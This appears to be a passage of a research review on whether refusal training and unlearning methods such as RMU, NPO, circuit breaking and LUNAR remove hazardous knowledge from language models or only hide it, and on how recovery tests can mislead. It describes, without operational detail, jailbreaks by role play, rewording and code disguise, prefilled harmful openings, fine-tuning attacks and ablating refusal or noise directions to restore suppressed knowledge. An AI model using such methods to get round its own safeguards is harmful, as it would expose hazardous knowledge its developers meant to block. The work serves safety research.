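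The judgement of harm can also outlast the refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the model still registered the request as harmful, and the judgement also survived fine-tuning attacks that taught models to accept harmful requests. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, confirmed the separation in five model families and found that it is widest in the later layers. They also found that jailbreaks differ:

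- Asking the model to play a character suppressed refusal but left the recognition of harm.
- Rewording the request suppressed the recognition of harm, while the refusal signal stayed active.
- Disguising the request as computer code suppressed both.

The rewording result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single direction determines whether a model refuses, since the models complied even when the signal was present. With role play and rewording, the internal signs of harm were also strong once the models were writing the reply, but by then it was too late for them to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly found that these signs become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer.

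Chua and colleagues then trained models so that recognising harm and refusing go together, which cut the average success rate of jailbreaks by a factor of about 4.7 in their two main models. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so the link may not explain the whole reduction. The difference between jailbreaks matters more to a developer considering a second defence, because a jailbreak that only suppresses refusal could leave intact a defence that relies on recognising the subject, while one that hides the harm might get past both defences.

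### The first words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly affects how a reply begins. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its replies with a refusal phrase cut that rate to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Even without safety training, the model had evidently learned from ordinary text that people who open with a refusal rarely go on to help.

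Safety training can exploit this shortcut. The probability of a reply is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, and so on. In the homework example, the model can make "144" an unlikely reply just by making it an unlikely opening. Qi and colleagues compared models with and without safety training word by word on harmful answers, and found that their predictions differed most over the first few words and much less after that. They suggest this is because the training examples almost never show a reply that starts harmful and then turns into a refusal.

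The knowledge therefore remains available once a reply gets past its opening. Supplying the first words of a harmful answer raised the rate of harmful replies from near zero to over 50%. A brief fine-tuning attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and it too changed the first few words most. So little training is unlikely to have taught the model much about the subjects it had been refusing to discuss.

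Refusal training can be made less shallow. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by training them on replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and that the effect continued deep into the reply. Stronger suppression makes a model's refusals harder to bypass, but it isn't evidence that the model has lost the underlying knowledge.

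### A model that does not know

Models also decline when they don't have the answer. A chatbot's reply when asked for tomorrow's lottery numbers may sound much like its refusal to explain how to pick a lock. If both replies come from the same mechanism, a refusal signal inside a model is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

The two mechanisms appear to overlap in part. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models, including refusals of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for different kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of these directions made the models refuse more requests of every kind, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. But ablating the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals of harmful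 requests, while the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the other groups.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tested the overlap more carefully in six models, using 213 matched sets of four prompts. The sets paired refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety with controls. The two kinds of refusal shared part of their direction, but each also had a part of its own. The controls ruled out similar wording in the prompts as the source of the shared part.

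Premise 2 therefore needs a qualification. General refusal training controls whether a model expresses its knowledge. It leaves any existing knowledge in place, at least in the open models that researchers have examined, but a model can also refuse questions it couldn't have answered. If someone ablated the homework helper's refusals, it would probably answer "144" when asked for 12 × 12. It might also produce six lottery numbers, but they would be made up. Likewise, if someone removed the refusal direction from an unlearned model, only correct answers would show that the knowledge was still there.

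The evidence that refusal training only suppresses knowledge is also weaker for targeted refusal training. Łucki and colleagues found that targeted training can lower a WMDP score almost as far as unlearning does. Suppression alone could produce a low score, but the experiments on general refusals don't show that targeted training has no other effect.

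## What unlearning changes inside a model

General refusal training appears to leave hazardous knowledge in the model, so the case for using both defences depends on premise 1, that unlearning removes that knowledge. The word "unlearning" covers methods that change a model in quite different ways, and premise 1 could be true of only some of them.

### The strict definition

In the classical sense, unlearning means undoing the effect of particular training data. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that researchers should use the word only in this sense. Suppose a developer trained a model on a dataset D and now wants to remove the effect of a subset F, the forget set. The developer could do this by training a new model from scratch on the remaining data, R. Unlearning succeeds if it makes the original model indistinguishable from the retrained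 one.

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the training texts, so training twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. The definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Let Θ′ be the unlearned model, Θ_R a model retrained on R, and 𝓛 the distribution of each. Exact unlearning requires 𝓛(Θ′) = 𝓛(Θ_R), which is rarely attainable for a large model, so most work allows a tolerance τ:

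Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Dist can be any sensible measure of the distance between two distributions. One popular version, inspired by research on privacy, requires that for every set S of possible outcomes

Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. The small numbers ε and δ set the tolerance.

Suppose a homework helper should unlearn the twelve times table. A helper retrained without the table would still answer "144" to 12 × 12 in, say, 10% of cases. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the unlearned helper may give that answer at most 1.105 × 10% + 1% ≈ 12% of the time. The same inequality with the two helpers swapped sets a minimum of about 8%. A helper that refuses every such question gives the answer 0% of the time, so it fails the test even though it never reveals the answer to pupils.

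This standard is too weak for safety in one respect. If a textbook in R contains the same facts as a deleted virology paper, the retrained model learns those facts from the textbook, and a correctly unlearned model may retain them. Yoon, Jun and No accept this because they aim to remove the influence of particular data. A developer worried about weapons needs the facts removed, whichever document they came from.

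The definition lets Dist compare the two models' weights or only their behaviour on some set of prompts. A model could match the retrained one on ordinary questions and still hold knowledge that a different prompt, or a change to its activations, would bring out. Passing a behavioural test is therefore some evidence for premise 1 but doesn't establish it.

The strict definition is still useful because it covers more than the answers in the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No give the example of a model trained without permission on another company's worked solutions to maths problems. If the training also made the model better at maths in general, refusing to repeat the solutions would not undo that improvement. Similarly, a model could lose every fact in a set of virology papers but keep a general skill at solving laboratory problems that it learned partly from those papers.

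### What else goes by the name

Yoon, Jun and No sort most of the other methods that researchers call unlearning into five categories.

| Category | What the developer changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lower output probability | How likely the model is to produce chosen text | Gradient ascent, NPO |
| Scrambled representations | The activations on chosen text, so that they become uninformative | RMU, circuit breaking |
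| Edited facts | What the model asserts about a person or thing | Training on made-up replacement answers |
| Trained refusal | Whether the model answers on the chosen subject | DPO with refusals as the preferred replies, LUNAR |
| Outside filters | The system around the model, with the weights unchanged | Checks on prompts and replies |

The categories overlap, and each describes a method's main purpose. The table puts some unlearning methods in the same category as refusal training and separates WMDP experiments from unlearning in the strict sense. Yoon, Jun and No class the WMDP experiments as capability suppression, because they target a subject area rather than a defined part of the training data, and success means a lower test score.

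One objection is that not answering may be enough when the danger is that users will see the information. Yoon, Jun and No agree that this is often enough if the developer only wants to control the model's output, but not if the protection has to survive later changes to the model. Another objection is that retraining a leading model for comparison is far too expensive. They reply that researchers can use a substitute, such as the last version saved before the model was trained on the forget set, or describe their goal as something other than unlearning.

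This is partly a dispute about words, and it doesn't settle premise 1. A method could fail the strict definition because it removes too much, and the hazardous knowledge would still be gone. To find out whether a method removes knowledge, we have to examine what its training rewards and which parts of the model it alters.

### RMU

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is the method that Li and colleagues proposed alongside the WMDP test. Before training, the developer picks a random direction u of length one and a large number c, and keeps a frozen copy of the original model. Training then minimises a loss with two parts, which *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes as a forget loss and a retain loss:

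loss = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the activation that the model computes for text x at a chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the frozen copy's activation for the same text. E is the average over a set of texts, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and α is the weight on the retain part. The first part pushes activations on hazardous text towards c·u, while the second keeps activations on other text where they were.

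In two dimensions, if u is (0.6, −0.8) and c is 100, the target is (60, −80). Suppose one sentence about viruses originally produced the activation (10, 5) and another produced (4, 9). RMU pushes both towards (60, −80). If training succeeded completely, both sentences would produce the same activation at this layer, and later layers would receive a very large vector containing no information about viruses.

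RMU therefore adds a link from hazardous subjects to noise. Training changes only a few neighbouring layers, so most of the weights stay the same. In the Golden Gate Bridge example, suppose the weight that links the bridge to San Francisco is in a later layer. RMU leaves that weight in place, but the number that represents the bridge no longer goes up when the text mentions it, so the model still stores the fact but can't reach it in the usual way.

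The method's history also suggests that it works mainly by disrupting the model's activations. Li and colleagues first pushed activations in a meaningful direction, which they found by comparing how the model represented a novice and an expert in the subject. According to the project's code notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the team switched in April 2024 to a simpler method "with similar performance" that uses a random direction. If pushing activations in a random direction works about as well as pushing them towards a novice's, the model probably fails the test because its activations are scrambled, not because it has come to resemble someone who never learned the subject.

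The link to noise can also be too broad. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single word from the forget set, in an otherwise harmless question, can make such a model misbehave. The paper compares these words to the triggers of a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model act differently when a certain word appears. A related weakness, according to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), is that the noise is applied regardless of which features in an activation carry the hazardous knowledge. These findings fit the loss in ordinary virology that Li and colleagues measured. They also make RMU look somewhat like refusal, since in both cases the model detects signs of a subject and blocks the answer.

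### What remains when the noise is gone

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, tested how much of RMU's effect comes from the noise. With full access to both models' weights, they compared Zephyr-7B with the version that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU. On hazardous questions, the two models' activations began to differ sharply at the layer RMU had targeted, where the treated model's activation vectors also became much longer. The treated model answered these questions with gibberish.

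Arditi and Chughtai then estimated the direction of the noise and ablated it. The model became mostly coherent again and regained about 71% of its lost WMDP score in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. As with the refusal direction, the knowledge behind the recovered answers must still have been in the weights. They concluded that RMU has a shallow part, the noise, and a deeper part that keeps some knowledge out of reach after the noise is gone. Some of the model's new answers to hazardous questions were fluent but differed from the original model's.

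They suggested an explanation for the deeper part. The RMU training changed only the weights through which MLP units write their output. A unit that used to respond to hazardous text by adding a useful fact may now add noise instead. Deleting the noise would not bring the fact back, because the unit's old output weights are gone. This would be real removal, on a small scale, but their preliminary experiments to test the idea were inconclusive.

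A simpler explanation is that one direction per subject did not capture all of the noise. When Łucki and colleagues used a more thorough ablation on the same model, its biology score returned to its level before unlearning. So most of the deeper part also looks like suppression, at least in biology. Arditi and Chughtai's analysis was informal, took a few days and covered one model, but duahaulaplanh reports a similar partial recovery in a smaller model from another family in a personal research note.

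Replying to the post, a co-author of the RMU paper explained that the paper had mostly considered attackers who use a provider's fine-tuning service, where the provider can apply unlearning afterwards. The co-author wrote, "I'm confused whether RMU should still be classified as an unlearning method", and was also unsure how to tell unlearning from robust refusal. "Circuit breaking", the name of a newer method based on RMU, seemed to the co-author a better description.

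Arditi answered that he thinks of refusal as a classifier in front of the model, which jailbreaks can bypass because the capability is still there underneath. He sees unlearning and circuit breaking as attempts to interfere with the capability itself. He therefore calls refusal shallow and the other two deep, though he didn't know whether others use the words this way. The distinction describes the purpose of each method well, but it is harder to apply to what RMU does, because his own analysis had just found that most of RMU's effect was shallow.

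### NPO

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) changes what the model is likely to write, and its loss has no term for activations. It replaced a cruder method, gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards to make the text in the forget set less likely. The loss in gradient ascent is the average logarithm of the answer's probability, π(y | x). Training has no natural stopping point because this loss falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that models trained with gradient ascent soon produce gibberish on every subject.

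They took their solution from DPO. Deleting the term for the preferred reply from its loss leaves −log σ(−β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]), where π_ref is again the probability in a frozen copy of the original model. Since −log σ(−z) equals log(1 + e^z), this simplifies, and with a constant in front the loss for one answer is

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^β)

The NPO loss can't fall below zero, and an answer's weight in training shrinks as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Suppose the homework helper originally answers "144" 60% of the time, and β is 0.5. The answer starts with a weight of 1, which falls to 0.67 when its probability reaches 15% and to 0.18 when it reaches 0.6%. Gradient ascent would keep the weight at 1. In a simple mathematical model, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the model away from the original in proportion to the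 number of training steps, while NPO moves it only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

NPO is therefore DPO without the refusal. Łucki and colleagues compared the two on hazardous biology, using the correct answers as the rejected replies in both cases and refusals as the preferred replies in DPO. The biology scores were similar, at 29.5% for NPO and 27.9% for DPO. NPO damaged general knowledge more than RMU did, lowering the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it to 57.1%.

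Developers usually add a retain term, which rewards correct answers to other questions. Models trained this way tend to give fluent wrong answers to the targeted questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact. They were surprised to find that a moderate amount of the retain term also improved forgetting. A model that didn't know a fact would often answer this way, so wrong answers are evidence of removal, but only weak evidence, because the loss would fall just as much if the model still had the right answer and had learned to replace it just before the output.

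Stronger evidence for NPO comes from Zhang and colleagues' comparison of their models with retrained ones. Using TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, they taught a chat model about all of them and then made it forget some. When it had to forget a tenth of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method whose result a statistical test could not clearly distinguish from a model that had never seen those authors. It also kept most of the model's general ability.

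That comes closer to the strict definition than anything reported for RMU. But the test compared the models only on the probability they assigned to correct answers relative to incorrect ones, which is a behavioural measure. The facts were also new to the model, which had learned them in a short round of extra training. Knowledge of virology comes from many documents in the original training data and is probably tied to much else the model knows, so success with invented authors is weak evidence that unlearning would work as well on virology.

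### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking extends the idea behind RMU from hazardous facts to harmful replies in general. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, presented it as an alternative to refusal training. They reasoned that an attacker can disguise a request in countless ways, but a model must pass through certain internal states to write a harmful reply, so a defence aimed at those states would not need to anticipate the disguise.

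Their main version trains on two losses:

rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h₀(x), h(x))), for harmful text
retain loss = ‖h₀(x) − h(x)‖, for other text

As before, h₀ is the original activation and h is the new one. cos is their cosine similarity, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the original activation is (10, 5), the rerouting loss reaches zero when the new activation is at right angles to it, for instance at (−5, 10), and turning it further does not lower the loss. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally.

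RMU pushes the model's activations on all hazardous text towards one random target, whereas circuit breaking only requires each activation to turn away from its original direction. Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's loss, but training did not converge in their setting.

Zou and colleagues designed circuit breaking as a second line of defence alongside refusal in the same model. For models that could already refuse, they included examples of refusals in the retain set so that training would preserve them. They also removed the requests from the harmful examples and kept only the replies, so that training would act on what happens after a refusal has failed.

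Across a range of attacks, circuit breaking reduced the average rate of harmful replies from 38.1% to 3.8% in a version of Llama 3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% in a version of Mistral. In the Llama model, the success rate of attacks that supplied the opening of a harmful reply fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. This is good evidence that circuit breaking compensates for the weakness of refusal training beyond the first few words of a reply. The activations began to change while the model was still processing the supplied opening.

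None of this shows that the knowledge is gone. Zou and colleagues describe their aim as removing the model's ability to produce harmful outputs, and training rewards only a change in activations. One of their comparisons suggests that such results require little removal of knowledge. They trained a small classifier to read the original model's activations and stop the reply if it detected harm. At about the same false-alarm rate as circuit breaking, the classifier cut the Llama model's average rate of harmful replies across five kinds of test from 32.6% to 6.8%. Circuit breaking cut it to 3.1%. The classifier changed nothing in the model, so all the knowledge was still there. However, it faced an easier test because the attackers didn't know about it.

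Zou and colleagues mention that one could also divert harmful activations towards a refusal direction, and leave this to future work.

### LUNAR, an unlearning method made out of refusal

*LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a method for unlearning private information, does something very similar. It is designed to make a model say plainly that it can't answer a question about deleted data, instead of inventing an answer or producing gibberish. Chat models can already decline questions, so LUNAR moves the activations for the forget set to where the model's activations are when it declines.

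The developer first collects reference prompts that the model won't answer. These can be harmful requests, which set off the model's safety training, or questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of an imaginary country. The "unlearning vector" r is the average activation on the reference prompts minus the average activation on the forget set. This is the same recipe that researchers use to find a refusal direction, with the forget set in place of harmless requests. Training then minimises

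‖a(x) − (a₀(x) + c·r)‖ for the forget set, and ‖a(x) − a₀(x)‖ for the retain set

where a(x) is the output of one MLP layer and a₀(x) is its original value. The number c, which *TULIP* (2026) includes in its account of the method, sets how far to move the activations. In the original version it is 1. Training changes only the output weights of the chosen layer and leaves the rest of the model frozen.

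Shen and colleagues give the example of a contract between two invented companies. When asked for the contract's date, a model retrained without the contract and a model treated with NPO both made one up, while a model treated with LUNAR replied that it could not determine the date. LUNAR's reply is the best of the three for a user, but it fails the strict definition of unlearning because it makes the unlearned model easy to tell apart from the retrained one. Yoon, Jun and No therefore class LUNAR as trained refusal.

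The arithmetic also suggests that LUNAR does not remove the knowledge. Suppose the average activation is (10, 5) on the forget set and (4, 13) on the reference prompts, so that r is (−6, 8). Two questions from the forget set at (11, 4) and (9, 6) should then move to (5, 12) and (3, 14), which leaves the distance and direction between them unchanged. LUNAR's training target therefore preserves every difference between hazardous texts, whereas RMU pushes them towards one point. A model that met LUNAR's target perfectly would still carry the information, but in a region where later layers produce a refusal.

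Refusal and unlearning are hard to treat as separate defences in LUNAR. If its reference prompts are harmful requests, LUNAR works by triggering the model's existing refusal behaviour, so disabling that behaviour could plausibly disable both defences. Using prompts about imaginary subjects instead might reduce this risk, although refusals for lack of knowledge share part of their direction with safety refusals. Shen and colleagues report that LUNAR withstood the attacks they tried, including some with full access to the model. But they tested it on invented people and contracts and on common knowledge, and the results may differ for hazardous knowledge.

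### Whether premise 1 holds

Premise 1 is mostly false for RMU. RMU trains the model to mask hazardous subjects with noise, and much of the knowledge returns when someone removes the noise. Some units may have lost what they stored, but there is little evidence for this.

For NPO, the evidence is more mixed but also points mostly to suppression. Its loss does not distinguish between removing an answer and hiding it, and the comparison with retrained models is encouraging only for small sets of recently learned facts. On hazardous biology, most of the methods that Łucki and colleagues tried recovered only part of the score that the NPO model had lost, but fine-tuning on enough text from outside the forget set recovered all of it. That text did not teach the hazardous material, so the model had probably kept the knowledge.

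Circuit breaking does not depend on premise 1, since its purpose is to interrupt harmful replies, and LUNAR contradicts the premise by design. A developer who needs the premise to be strictly true would do better to filter hazardous text out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

If premise 1 does not hold, the second defence can still stop an attacker who gets past refusal, as circuit breaking did when attackers supplied the opening of the model's response. But it only adds another barrier to the same knowledge.

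## What counts as recovering knowledge

Much of the evidence against premise 1 has the same form. An unlearned model scores near chance on a test such as WMDP, researchers alter the model or its prompts, and the score goes up. This could happen because the knowledge was still in the model, because the researchers taught it the answers again, because it got better at guessing, or because they repaired general damage to the model. Only the first explanation would show that unlearning had failed to remove the knowledge.

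### Four reasons a score can rise

Suppose the homework helper takes a test of 100 multiplication questions with four options each. If it can answer K questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is K + (100 − K)/4. That gives 85 for K = 80 and 25 for K = 0. After unlearning, the helper scores 25. Someone then intervenes and the score rises to 55, the expected score for K = 40.

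An unlearned model may still have hidden knowledge. If ablating a direction brings back 40 answers, they must have been in the weights. A useful check is to compare the unlearned model with one that never learned the material. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison for models that take both images and text. It reused questions the models had got wrong, with the answer options reordered. On one science test, the unlearned models got 25% of these questions right in every new order, compared with 6% for a model retrained without the material. This is good evidence of hidden knowledge, although a second test showed almost no difference (9% and 7%).

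The helper may instead have learned the answers again. Suppose the intervention was further training on a worksheet with 40 of the 100 answers. The helper now gets those 40 right and guesses the other 60, which gives 40 + 15 = 55. It still scores 25% on the questions that weren't on the worksheet, so testing it on only those questions would reveal the relearning. Prompts can also give away answers. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, dropped one automated jailbreak method from their tests because its prompts often contained clues or partial answers.

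A helper can get better at guessing without learning any multiplication. If the correct option is the longest in 55 of the 100 questions, a helper that learns to pick the longest option scores 55. WMDP has this weakness. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, and that three language models could guess the answers to 405 of the 1,273 questions from the options alone. Learning the answer format can also raise a score. A helper that writes "144" when the test expects a letter gets no credit until it learns to write "C".

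The last possibility is that the training repairs a general ability. Suppose unlearning removed the twelve times table but also broke the helper's ability to add. After someone trains it on ordinary sums, it can work out 12 × 12 as 120 + 24. If it works out 40 answers this way and guesses the rest, it scores 55, though the weights never held those 40 answers. Its scores on other arithmetic tests should rise too.

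Unlearning often damages a model's general abilities enough that, if the model later improves on WMDP, some of the improvement may come from reading and reasoning better rather than from recovering hazardous knowledge. Diamant and colleagues used a language model to write 100 harmless biology questions on topics close to the hazardous ones. Llama-3-8B answered all of them correctly before unlearning with RMU and 26% afterwards, which is about chance. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 60% to 40%.

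### Training on some facts and testing on others

A single round of fine-tuning could have all four effects at once. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that separates hidden knowledge from relearning.

They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but suppose the correct answer had been 1949. If unlearning removes the fact, the weights it leaves behind should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

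I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the model's weights before unlearning and U(θ) is the weights afterwards. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another. Knowing when the World Health Organization was founded, for example, doesn't help in working out when Juan Carlos became King of Spain. They apply unlearning to all the facts, split them at random into five groups of 157, retrain the model on four groups and test it on the fifth. If retraining on the four groups brings back facts in the fifth, those facts were probably still in the weights. This can happen if unlearning trained the model to withhold such facts in general, and retraining on some of them reverses that for all of them.

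Three of Deeb and Roger's datasets contain facts that the model learned in its original training. One covers the years of twentieth-century events, another groups MMLU questions into subjects with little overlap, and the third is a filtered version of WMDP. Many WMDP questions rely on the same information, so the filter kept only 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. A fourth dataset pairs random names with random years of birth, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model.

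Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. In the main results, unlearning cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set, which makes a general repair an unlikely explanation for any later improvement. The outcome measure is

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

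with both accuracies taken on the group of facts left out of the retraining. The rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets of facts from the original training. It includes lucky guesses, so it overstates recovery somewhat. If the original model scores 80%, an unlearned model that has recovered nothing still scores about 25%, which is a rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, so most of the knowledge had come back.

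For the birthdays, by contrast, the rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, which is about what guessing would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short extra round of training are superficial and easy to undo. Alternatively, the model may memorise random facts in isolation, so that retraining on some has no effect on the rest. But the dates of historical events seem nearly as isolated, and those did come back. Either way, the result is another reason to doubt that NPO's success with invented authors would carry over to hazardous knowledge, although Deeb and Roger did not test NPO.

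They also checked the method on cases where they knew the answer. To see whether it detects hidden knowledge, they taught a model random birthdays using one part of the network, then trained only the other part to withhold some of them, so the birthdays were still in the weights. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. To see whether the method gives false alarms, they retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays. Its best score on the birthdays left out of the retraining was 31.2%, not far above chance.

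However, the test is sensitive to small flaws in the data. An earlier version of the birthday dataset accidentally listed a few names twice, with different years, and with that version retraining seemed to recover the birthdays after every method. After the duplicates were replaced, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

A low recovery rate does not prove removal either. If each fact were hidden in a different way, retraining on some would not bring back the others. The test also cannot measure the loss of a general skill such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent facts.

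Other work supports the idea that retraining undoes a shared block. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes that unlearning adds a single inhibitor, which further training removes. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased clauses, which are small logical rules, from neural networks and then trained the networks on unrelated clauses. The weights moved almost entirely back along the path the erasure had taken. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) found that forgotten knowledge returned in fewer training steps when it was more accessible inside the model before retraining (rank correlation −0.70). This suggests that retraining does not simply teach the facts from scratch.

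The shared block may depend more on a question's form than on its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to unlearn the names of ten invented authors. Training it afterwards on similarly worded questions about other authors brought the names back more reliably than training it on other facts about the same ten. They counted only exact full names, which a model is very unlikely to guess, so the names must still have been in the weights. Using varied rewordings of the forget set for unlearning greatly weakened this kind of recovery.

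### Why many tests are inconclusive

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues argue that common tests can overstate or understate how well unlearning has worked.

One experiment tested whether training a model on some facts leaves it ignorant of the others. It used Phi-1.5, a small model released before the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset were invented. After training on some multiple-choice questions about these authors, the model did significantly better on questions it had not seen. It could not have remembered the answers, so it must have picked up patterns that the questions share. A test that trains a model on some of these questions and scores it on the rest could therefore appear to recover knowledge the model never had.

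Deeb and Roger ruled this out for the birthdays, but not for the facts from the original training, because every version of Llama 3 had learned those facts. The improvement in the birthday check was only about six points, far too little to explain a return to nearly the original score. But WMDP questions probably have more patterns to exploit than random birthdays, so the effect could be larger for them.

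Prompts can also add information. Łucki and colleagues used a computer search to find a string of text that raised an unlearned model's biology score to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues calculate that specifying the right option for 55% of about 1,300 questions takes roughly 1,430 bits, and that the string could hold about 1,500, so in principle it could have contained those answers. This seems unlikely, because the search used only a handful of the questions and had no access to the answers to the rest.

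Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP biology answers and used that copy to find a string. Adding the string to the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original model had not been through unlearning, so a prompt can raise a score by about 14 points without reversing any. The string may have carried information from the copy that had seen the answers, or it may have helped a weak model handle the test format.

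Measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. A researcher can take the letter from A to D to which the model assigns the highest probability, compare the probabilities of the four full answers, or check a reply that the model writes. With an optimised string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% by letter but 26.3% when Feng and colleagues checked its written answers. Fine-tuning attacks also restored scores by letter more fully than scores by answer text, particularly for NPO.

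Even the ranking of methods can depend on the form of the answer. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest prompt that would produce each correct answer, since a short prompt suggests that the model has memorised the text. When the model only had to choose a letter, both RMU and NPO made the correct answers slightly harder to get than in the original model. When it had to write out answers to biology questions, RMU made them harder to get, but NPO made them easier.

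They propose two principles. A test should add as little information to the model as possible, and it should reflect how people will actually use the model. They also recommend three practices:

- stating a budget for the information that an attack may add
- reporting results across several question formats
- treating memorised text as proof that unlearning failed, but not treating its absence as proof of success

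These objections rest on a few methods and academic datasets, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. The objections show that a rise in a score can be misleading, but not how often it is. The best response is to run the same procedure on a model that never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues were able to do this because they trained models from scratch, with and without text on hazardous biology.

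Their results show that the baseline should be the score of a model that has seen very little of the material, rather than chance. On the 868 biology questions left after removing those that models could guess from the options, the most strictly filtered model still scored 35%, compared with 43% for the unfiltered one. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered model scored 24% and the unfiltered one 36%. A rise from chance (25%) to 35% on the multiple-choice version would be weak evidence of hidden knowledge, since the filtered model does as well.

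O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on harmless text unrelated to biology. The filtered models' scores did not rise, so this training neither taught the hazardous material nor noticeably improved their guessing. But the same training quickly defeated circuit breaking in a model that had seen the hazardous text. Since circuit breaking had barely affected that model's general abilities, by far the best explanation for the recovery is that the knowledge had been hidden.

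### What multiple-choice scores miss

With the right controls, a WMDP score can be informative about a model's knowledge, but it is much less informative about refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues found that chat models answer multiple-choice WMDP questions that they often decline in open-ended form, and investigated why.

They removed the answer options from all the questions and reworded those that no longer made sense. Llama-3.1-8B then answered each open-ended question ten times and Qwen3-8B eight times. Only about 10% of Llama's replies and 1% of Qwen's were refusals, so the contrast concerns a minority of the questions.

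Epifantsev and colleagues then estimated, at successive layers, what each model would output next. When the questions were multiple-choice, the correct letter became likely within a few middle layers, while the probability of the word that usually opens a refusal stayed near zero. When the questions were open-ended, the probability of that word rose gradually over many layers, and rose more for questions the model usually refused.

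Researchers found similar results when they measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction on questions that Llama usually refused.

| Input to Llama-3.1-8B | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless requests | about 0.03 |
| WMDP questions, multiple-choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| The same questions, open-ended | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Clearly harmful requests | about 0.34 |

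By this measure, the multiple-choice questions score as almost harmless. The open-ended ones are only about a quarter of the way from harmless to clearly harmful, which may be because WMDP deliberately leaves out the most dangerous material. Ablating the refusal direction barely changed the probabilities of the answer letters, so the direction seems to have little to do with which answer is right.

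Ablating the ten attention heads in Llama that contribute most to the answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to between 0.64 and 0.65. It also raised the probability of the word that opens a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers had little effect. This is evidence that choosing a letter suppresses refusal, but the effect is small, since the model would still refuse only about one time in twenty after the ablation.

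The instruction to reply with a single letter had a larger effect than the options did, because a one-letter reply leaves no room for a refusal. On the questions Llama usually refused, the probability of a refusal was about 0.5 with the options alone and about 0.05 with the instruction added.

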